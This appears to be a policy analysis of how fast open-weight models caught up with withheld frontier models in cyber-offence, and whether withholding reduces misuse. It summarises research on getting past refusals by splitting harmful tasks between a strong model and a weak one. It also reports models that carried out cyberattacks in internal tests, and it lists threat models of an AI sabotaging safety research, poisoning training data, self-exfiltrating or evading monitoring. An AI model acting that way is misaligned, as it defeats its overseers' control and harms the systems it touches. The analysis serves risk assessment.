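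The lag was larger on long attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the hacking frontier when released. DeepSeek was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, outside AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few simulated networks. It also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

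AISI made no special effort at elicitation, so it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. It also cautioned that the open-weight models had caught up only with the closed models of February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and the earlier lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

Other groups have measured the lag with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives one measurement, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers another by Lyptus Research. Epoch AI tracks general capability, and its October figure for hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

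| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4; 5 |
| AISI | Long attacks | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | Just under 7; more than 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Open models generally | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 |
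| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

There are fewer measurements in biology. SecureBio's estimate of about four months is similar to Epoch AI's figure for general capability, but AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

### How soon open weights reached Mythos Preview's level

Kimi K3, released in July, matched only part of the April jump. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. But on ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target. CAISI found that the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws. The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 sustained long attacks much better than GLM-5.2 but solved nothing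 in the hardest set.

GLM-5.3 came closer to matching Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, giving access only to selected security partners. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits unaided. By that account, open weights followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview by just under five months.

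Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing both that its head start was real and that a rival's model is dangerous. Other results are less clear-cut. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in October GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result yet for an open model but still behind the leaders. Counted back from GLM-5.3's release, Barry's six to seven months would put the model level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Five months is a fair estimate of how long it took for some of Mythos Preview's exploit-building ability to become available for download, but it is probably too short for all of it.

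By then, the most capable models had improved further. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, had completed an attack on a better-defended network, one with no deliberately planted way in, in every finished run.

### Models cheap enough to run widely

At advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, so the price of frontier-level work on short tasks had fallen about 45-fold in five months. Prices for long attacks can't be compared this way, because DeepSeek often couldn't get as far.

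*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled. By August, security researchers were increasingly worried about cheap mid-range models, according to *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026). It takes longer before such a model can run on a home computer. According to *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025), the gap between needing a world-class computing cluster and needing only a high-end gaming chip is often just a couple of years.

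### Why capabilities spread

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, for reasons set out by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Hardware performs more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations. If i is the money a developer spends on computation, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance p, then

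p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time. The investment i needed to reach a given performance p therefore falls, so more developers can afford a model that performs at that level. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Performance also rises for a given investment, so a developer that keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. They call this the performance effect.

In Pilz and colleagues' data, AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition result every nine months. Together, these would cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A $100 million training run would cost about $28 million a year later and $8 million after two years. A company that spent $100 million after one year would get a model that would have cost $356 million at the start.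 The rate may differ for language models, but the one example they give is close to it. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

As costs fall, more developers cross a fixed capability threshold, even if the leading company keeps its lead. Leading companies also increase their spending, which widens their lead, though followers can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Large developers may never have much of a lead in some biological tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

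A developer that is catching up doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows the initial stage. In two months, this more than doubled the model's scores on exploit tests. Z.ai writes that hacking ability grew faster than it expected, although Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks.

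A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that unauthorised copies made this way perform worse than the original but look comparable on selected tests, at a fraction of the cost. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this as a general claim, citing the hacking ability of GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as a counterexample. Withholding a model prevents distillation for a while, because outsiders cannot collect its answers, but releasing a filtered version such as Fable 5 makes it partly possible again.

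AI methods spread less through publication than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think leading companies' methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

Theft or a leak of the model's weights would end the lag at once. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Sharing a withheld model's weights with trusted partners carries the same risk, which a developer can mostly avoid by letting partners use the model only through its own service.

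### Adaptation periods

Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that governments can't contain a fixed capability indefinitely, because as costs fell they would have to watch more and more people and smaller and smaller computers. Delaying its spread by months or years is feasible, and worthwhile if society uses the time to prepare.

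Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability without changing who has it. Avoidance measures make harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, as when countries agree to prosecute hackers across borders. Defensive measures, such as repairing software, make an attempt less likely to succeed. Remedies limit the damage from a successful attack. For example, backup systems can let a hospital keep treating patients. Only some of this work requires the withheld model, and much of it requires no AI.

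Preparation can start before the dangerous model exists, if someone sees it coming:

preparation time = warning before the capability appears + lag after it appears

Toner therefore also proposes forecasting as a way to lengthen the buffer. By 2025 developers were testing how much their models helped people make biological weapons, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation period for that capability had already begun. In 2026 Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons.

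### What a lead of four or eight months can fix

Suppose important software contains a fixed number of dangerous flaws, and defenders using the withheld model fix half of those remaining every h months. After a lead of L months, the share they have fixed is

1 − (1/2)^(L/h)

If h is four months, defenders fix half the flaws during a four-month lead and three quarters during an eight-month lead, because they fix half of the remaining flaws every four months. At this rate, they would fix 65% to 82% of the flaws in the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025, and 50% to 70% in the 4 to 7 months of 2026. If defenders need a year to fix half the flaws, they fix only about a fifth during a four-month lead.

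Under Project Glasswing, flaws in open-source software were at first fixed more slowly than the four-month assumption implies. By 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic estimated that its scans had found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. It had reported 530 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. That is 14% of the reported flaws and 2% of the estimated total. If the number of unfixed flaws had halved every four months, about 23% would have been fixed in six weeks.

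Anthropic expected patching to speed up, since maintainers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. It may also have missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But there were too few people to fix the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did not need the withheld model, so some of this patching could have happened without Project Glasswing, although Anthropic says the project spurred other organisations to check their code. Anthropic did not say how many of the Glasswing partners' 10,000 or more serious flaws had been fixed, but one partner, Palo Alto Networks, included more than five times its usual number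 of patches in a release. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

Outsiders had trouble checking Glasswing's results. The security firm VulnCheck counted 40 public flaw records that credited Anthropic researchers, but only one named Glasswing. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't document. Researchers normally withhold details of a flaw while users are still exposed, so any early public count will be too low. The May figures also predate the release of GLM-5.3's open weights by three months, and maintainers may have fixed many more flaws in that time.

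### Fixes that arrive late or never

A patch protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers before then by showing them where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this by giving GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

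The attack worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. Developing the attack cost more than $100,000, mostly one-off spending on experiments and a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack.

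A lead of several months doesn't help much with flaws like these, because every published fix starts a new race between attackers and the people installing it. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Equipment that its owner updates once a year, or never, stays exposed long after a patch has revealed the flaw. A critic of open release points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If 20% of machines never receive the fixes, an eight-month lead closes 60% of the openings instead of 75%.

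### New flaws and slow defences

The calculation also assumed that no new flaws appear. Suppose software starts with 100 flaws, defenders work at the same four-month rate, and programmers introduce ten new flaws a month. After t months the number remaining is about

58 + 42 × (1/2)^(t/4)

That leaves 79 flaws after four months and 68 after eight, instead of 50 and 25. However long the lead lasts, the number never falls below 58. With more than about 17 new flaws a month, it would rise from the start.

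Recorded software flaws climbed steeply in 2026, and people nicknamed one wave of serious disclosures "Black October" (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). The increase is ambiguous, because the count rises both when defenders find old flaws faster and when programmers add new ones. Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level with little visible harm. After the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". Even if the harm stays limited, it is weak evidence about what would have happened if attackers had had such a model in April, because GLM-5.3 arrived after nearly five months of repairs.

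Biological defences mostly take longer than software repairs. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens. Governments could buy masks or tighten screening within months, but a vaccine protects nobody until it is finished. If a broad vaccine takes five years to develop, a four-month lag covers about 7% of that time.

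Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In biology, most of the preparation time therefore has to come from warnings issued years before a model reaches the danger threshold.

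## The argument that withholding is pointless, premise by premise

Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that some researchers doubted how much danger it added, because smaller models that anyone could download might already do much of the same work. On that view, withholding the model inconvenienced honest users and left attackers about where they were. Getting from "a weaker model can do this too" to "withholding is pointless" takes five premises:

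1. A released model has crossed the capability threshold.
2. People who want to misuse that model face safeguards no stronger than the withheld model would have if its developer released it.
3. Harm depends on whether a model is over the threshold, not on how far over it is.
4. The people likely to misuse the weaker model can do whatever work it takes to lift it over the threshold.
5. One more route to the same ability adds no harm.

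If all five are true, withholding the stronger model prevents no misuse. If any of them is false, withholding may prevent some.

### Keeping to one threshold

The argument holds only if the released model crosses the same threshold that led the developer to withhold the stronger one. In spring 2026, released models could spot serious flaws in code that someone had already narrowed down, but they could not reliably build exploits against well-defended software. Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at building those exploits. The spotting results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview added nothing, because they concern a different threshold.

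The premise became much more plausible at the end of August, when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits unaided. The argument about the same withheld model could therefore fail in April and be at least arguable in September, so a developer that relies on it or rejects it has to keep checking which other models are available.

### What stands between an attacker and the model

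Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's hacking tests, but only with its safeguards off, and the public gets it with filters on. Most attackers can't use the ability the tests measured, so the release of Opus 5.5 is a poor reason to release Mythos 5.1 without filters. GLM-5.3 is different because anyone who downloads it can train away its refusals, and no release of Mythos Preview could have been less protected than that. Opus 4.6 had no filters on hacking in April, so the premise about safeguards was true for whatever Opus 4.6 could do.

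Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, and *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives more detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the biological filters for about 50,000 outside contractors. It also switched off logging, so Anthropic's normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse, and the contractors were not the general public. But during those months, both outsiders and Anthropic itself would have misjudged how well the filters protected its models.

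The premise can also be true because the stronger model would have very good safeguards. Fable 5 redirects flagged hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that this makes Fable 5 perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking, so an attacker already using Opus 4.8 gains little by switching. This is the best case for the argument, but it only supports releasing the stronger model with strict filters.

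### Reliability, speed and cost

Two models can both be able to build an exploit and still be worth very different amounts to an attacker. With a fixed budget,

expected number of exploits = (budget / cost per attempt) × chance of success per attempt

On the Firefox test, under the assumptions given earlier, a budget that produces one exploit with Opus 4.6 would produce about 18 with Mythos Preview. Both models are over the threshold if it is defined as ever having built a working exploit.

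Speed can matter even more, because defenders work to a schedule. Suppose a developer publishes a fix a week before users receive it, and two models can each turn the published fix into an attack. One takes ten days, by which time users who update are protected. The other takes 12 hours, which leaves the attacker six and a half days to use the attack on those same users.

The design of safety frameworks suggests that harm keeps growing above a threshold. Anthropic's framework has a second, higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which would be unnecessary if additional capability above the first didn't matter.

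The premise still holds in some cases. A thief who wants to break into one particular company needs one exploit that works, and a second adds little. Attackers may also be limited by something other than the model. A ransomware gang that can negotiate with only five victims a week has limited use for 50 break-ins a week, though it could choose the five richest.

### Who can lift the weaker model

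Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that smaller models might get results comparable to Mythos Preview's, but that this would take more technical skill, careful prompting and better tools. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan pointed out that people had already picked out the flawed code in AISLE's tests. Much of the difficulty is in finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and then verifying that it can be exploited, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview did both on its own.

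Whether the missing skill protects anyone depends on the attacker. A rough division would be:

| Attacker | Able to lift a weaker model? | What withholding the stronger model takes away |
|---|---|---|
| A government hacking agency | Yes, with its own staff | Some speed and some savings |
| An organised criminal gang | Often, by hiring someone or copying tools | Reliability, and the ability to attack many targets cheaply |
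| A person with little training | Only if someone else supplies a finished tool | Most of the ability |

Withholding therefore protects less against attackers with more resources. The benefit is real if the worry is a large number of unskilled people, but much smaller if it is a hostile government.

The bottom row of the table can change quickly. Once an expert or another AI model has built a good scaffold, anyone with a copy can use it. So the premise about skill tends to become truer with time, and publishing a single scaffold could make it true for thousands of people at once.

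### One more route to the same ability

Suppose the withheld model is no better than one that attackers already have. Releasing it can still add harm if:

- it reaches people who weren't using the first model, perhaps because they lack the hardware to run large open weights;
- the first model's developer might switch it off or improve its filters;
- the first model has limits on use, so that attackers can't do everything they want with it;
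- attackers can combine the two models to do something that neither does alone.

The number of users matters most when one success is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose each person with access to a model has a 0.1% chance per year of using it to start an outbreak, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one outbreak in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

That makes the chance of disaster about 9.5% with 100 people and 18% with 200. A second route that doubles the number of people with access therefore nearly doubles the chance of disaster, even though the ability is not new. With 5,000 people the chance is already above 99%, so doubling the number barely raises it. The premise is therefore close to true only when so many people have the ability that disaster is almost certain, or when the new route gives access to nobody new.

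In 2016, for example, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a collection of exploits that most people believe the US National Security Agency had developed. Nolan recounts that the WannaCry attack later used some of the leaked code and that NotPetya relied on EternalBlue, an exploit linked to the agency. Both attacks were among the most damaging in recent history. At least one capable organisation apparently had these exploits before the leak, but they did far more damage once anyone could use them. The leak is also a warning about withholding, because the agency had kept its tools secret and lost them anyway.

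The ability is also harder to take back when people can get it by several routes. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, nobody could use them. If another company had offered an equally capable service, attackers could have moved to it.

### Combinations of models that are each safe alone

The fourth item in that list has the most direct evidence. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an attacker who has a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that doesn't. Many harmful tasks contain a hard part that looks innocent and an easy part that is plainly malicious. The attacker can give the hard part to the strong model without tricking it into breaking its rules, and give the easy part to the weak one.

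In one experiment, the goal was to write working code with a deliberate security hole, which someone might slip into a shared software project and exploit later. The researchers used 100 programming questions with three possible holes each, for a total of 300 tasks. The strong model wrote a secure program from a prompt that didn't mention a hole, and the weak model then edited it to add one. The researchers compared this with asking each model to do the whole job alone, either in one request or in two steps.

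For tasks that are hard to split by hand, the weak model generated three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. The researchers tried this on 130 hacking tasks, each of which a single script could accomplish. In an image test, DALL-E 3 drew a clothed person in an unusual setting and a version of Stable Diffusion removed the clothes.

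| Harmful task | Weak model alone, best method | Strong model alone, best method | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a hidden hole (Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus) | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Nude images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |

In the first row, adding a strong model that refused every harmful request raised the attacker's success rate by about 39 percentage points. This increase would not show up in tests of each model alone.

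The exact percentages may be unreliable, because GPT-4 judged whether the code and scripts worked and a language model had written the tasks. The researchers also didn't try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so for some tasks a jailbreak might have worked better than combining the weak and strong models. The models are also several generations old, and today's open-weight models can do many of the hard parts themselves, which leaves less for a strong model to contribute. But success generally rose with the quality of both models, so better weak models don't necessarily make the strong one redundant.

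This result suggests that a weaker model in public use may make a stronger one more dangerous to release, rather than harmless as the argument assumes. If attackers can combine the two, they can use the weaker model for the malicious steps that the stronger one refuses. Jones and colleagues similarly conclude that even a well-behaved model could add a large marginal risk. They advise developers to keep testing a model after release, since each new model from any developer creates new combinations.

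Taken too far, though, the same reasoning would justify withholding almost anything useful. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that is only good at explaining information, such as summarising a server's logs. It could help an attacker by simplifying material for a weaker model, but it could also help the server's owner notice the attack. They want developers to weigh such benefits against the risks. Their finding is a reason to doubt that refusals remove all the danger, but it doesn't establish whether the remaining danger is large enough to justify withholding.

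### If all five premises hold

Even then, it doesn't follow that the developer should release the stronger model. Suppose attackers would do 100 units of damage a year with neither model, and 130 with either one or both. Withholding the stronger model prevents no damage while the weaker one is freely available, and restricting the weaker one would prevent none if the stronger one were freely available. Restricting both would prevent 30 units of damage a year, a benefit that is missed when each restriction is judged separately.

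The five premises show at most that the two models deserve the same treatment, which could mean releasing the stronger model or restricting the weaker one. Anthropic chose restriction in September, when it gave Opus 5.5, and then the cheaper Sonnet 5.5, safeguards similar to those on its most capable public models. A company that sells both models can restrict the weaker one whenever it likes. But when the weaker model belongs to a rival, each company can point to the other's model as a reason for doing nothing, and some safety frameworks have clauses that allow roughly that.

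The argument is hardest to answer when the weaker model is open-weight, because nobody can recall the copies. If GLM-5.3 gave every likely attacker everything a withheld model would, withholding the stronger model would have drawbacks and no benefit in preventing misuse. The money and effort would do more good in repairing software. But developers would have to compare GLM-5.3 with each new model separately, and by November the best withheld models were well ahead of Mythos Preview.

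### The case for wider release

Withholding has drawbacks whether or not the five premises hold. The most obvious is that many defenders can't use the model. Nolan reports that some security experts and open-source developers thought the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, instead of only the partners Anthropic had chosen for Project Glasswing. A small hospital supplier outside the project, for example, also has flaws in its software.

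It is uncertain how much more defenders would have fixed with wider access to the model. Volunteer open-source projects were already short of people to check and apply fixes, so giving the model to thousands more bug hunters would have lengthened their queues. The case for giving defenders access is strongest for companies with staff to repair their own code, though some of them were already getting a lot done with Opus 4.7, a released model.

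Another objection concerns Anthropic's power to decide which organisations would get early protection, while the rest had no say. This objection would stand even if every choice Anthropic made had been correct. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that whatever the right decision was, it was striking how much everyone depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Anthropic had briefed the US government before the announcement, but a briefing does not give officials or the public a vote.

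Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made a different case in April, urging Anthropic to make Mythos available to everyone in a version that erred toward refusing hacking requests, or that passed risky ones to a weaker model, as OpenAI had done with its coding agent Codex. Barak argued that developers learn much more about a model once the public uses it, and that keeping a model for internal use is itself risky. Barak added that if Anthropic trusted its safeguards, it could start with overly strict ones and relax them later.

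Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejected this. He saw the appeal of learning by releasing, but thought defenders needed enough of a head start to secure at least the most important software. A reader replied that strict refusals, perhaps with identity checks on users, should prevent much of the misuse, and that the worst risks came from internal use anyway.

The two sides differ mainly over how far to trust filters that few people outside Anthropic have tested. In April, Anthropic maintained that it had no filters good enough. If that was true, Barak's proposal would have meant releasing the model behind safeguards its own developer didn't trust, and the mistake would have been hard to undo once attackers had working exploits. Nine weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5, which passes risky requests to a weaker model much as Barak had suggested. In practice, the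 disagreement was over a nine-week delay, which gave partners time to begin repairs and Anthropic time to test its filters, but left ordinary users without a model they could have used for work unrelated to hacking.

The work of Jones and colleagues counts somewhat against Barak's proposal, because a strict filter on hacking would still let through the innocent-looking parts of a malicious task. It counts equally against Fable 5.

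### Loss of control

Everything so far has concerned misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Loss of control is a different danger, in which a model takes harmful actions that neither its developer nor its users wanted. Withholding a model from the public does little to prevent this, because the developer's staff still use it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates catastrophic harm from a model's misbehaviour as less likely in external use than in internal use. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the harms it considers include a model undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, leaving hidden weaknesses in code that a later model could exploit, and copying itself out of the company. A model working inside the company has far better opportunities to do most of these things than one answering a customer's questions, which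 helps to explain the rating.

The argument about weaker models doesn't apply when Anthropic's staff give their own model access to the company's code. That access doesn't become safer just because a rival's open-weight model can do the same work.

A model withheld from customers can still break into somebody's systems during testing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased, carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic unintentionally gave models open internet access 141,006 times in its evaluations, and noticed only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

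### The models that only Anthropic's staff used

The August report also disclosed two models the public had not heard of. Model 1 is roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even internally. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff used it heavily for coding, longer agentic tasks, and generating training data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

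The size of Model 2's lead depends on the test. On CoBench, Anthropic's internal benchmark of 449 real problems from its research and engineering, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its whole technical staff would score at least 85%. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz equates that lead to about a month of progress and suspects it is an underestimate. Anthropic judged the improvement noticeable but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

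Model 2 fits the definition of a withheld model, but Anthropic may have withheld it for reasons other than danger. Anthropic had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. Mowshowitz thought the model might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release. Outsiders who judged Anthropic by its public models in July would have underestimated what its staff were using. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on the day Anthropic published the report, so the gap between open-weight models and Mythos Preview was closing while Anthropic was already using a stronger model internally.

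Anthropic does monitor internal use. Mowshowitz describes two automated systems, built on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, that review samples of what models do for staff. They pass the most worrying cases to people, who look at around 50 a week. A model could in principle predict some of the activity that the samples miss, and Anthropic acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. Anthropic had also limited Model 2 to areas with better controls at first, then extended its use.

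In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. On automated research, it judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its development work, but with less confidence than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. An outside review also supports caution about automated research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on it in the previous report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk for Opus 4.6.

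### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most capable models and described the steps the company was already taking voluntarily (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). One step was to pause the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic could improve the filters that detect misuse, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

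GLM-5.3's weights had been available for three months by then. Anthropic evidently didn't think that an open-weight model over the threshold made its own next release harmless. Its stated reason was that more capable models need better filters, which in effect rejects the premise that capability above the threshold doesn't matter. Anthropic also stands to gain from being seen as careful, but the pause delayed products it could have sold.

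Anthropic announced a separate delay on the same day as the pause on releases. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In the meantime, the company moved more than 100 employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

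Two other steps apply to models that the public can't use. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting what staff could do with it while the company kept testing it and strengthened monitoring. It also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making future models more capable. The company is concerned about a cycle in which models build better models with little human involvement.

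Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland welcomes the wait, partly as practice, but wants a longer one.

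A delay before internal use gives staff time to find problems while a new model has less influence over its successors. Fourteen days is short, given that Anthropic took almost a year to notice that its biological filters were off for 50,000 contractors.

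## How company safety frameworks assess weaker and already released models

Anthropic's leaders decided case by case to withhold Mythos Preview and later to pause new releases. Safety frameworks exist partly to settle such questions in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one. Among other things, it compared how hard companies try to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, and when they test. These two choices largely determine whether a weaker model, or one already on sale, gets a serious assessment.

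### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reached version 2 in April 2025. All three companies define their main misuse thresholds by what a model can help someone do, so a model can cross one even if it is not the company's most capable.

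| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use existing kinds of weapon; a higher threshold covers new kinds | None | Could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Has substantially sped up AI progress; a higher threshold covers automating any Google team that improves AI |
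| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | High: helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant |

A threshold based on how much a model helps someone cause harm needs a baseline for comparison. Google DeepMind measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers a model that lets a well-funded team do what, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Because these baselines are fixed so far back, a new model's added help doesn't look smaller just because similar models have since been released.

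The AI research thresholds differ because they partly compare the current pace of progress with the past pace. Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline rate. If developers normally increased computation threefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, a normal year would bring a ninefold gain, and a doubled year would bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be far slower without it. A doubling is also hard to attribute to one model, because thousands of copies of a cheaper model might contribute more than a few copies of the best one.

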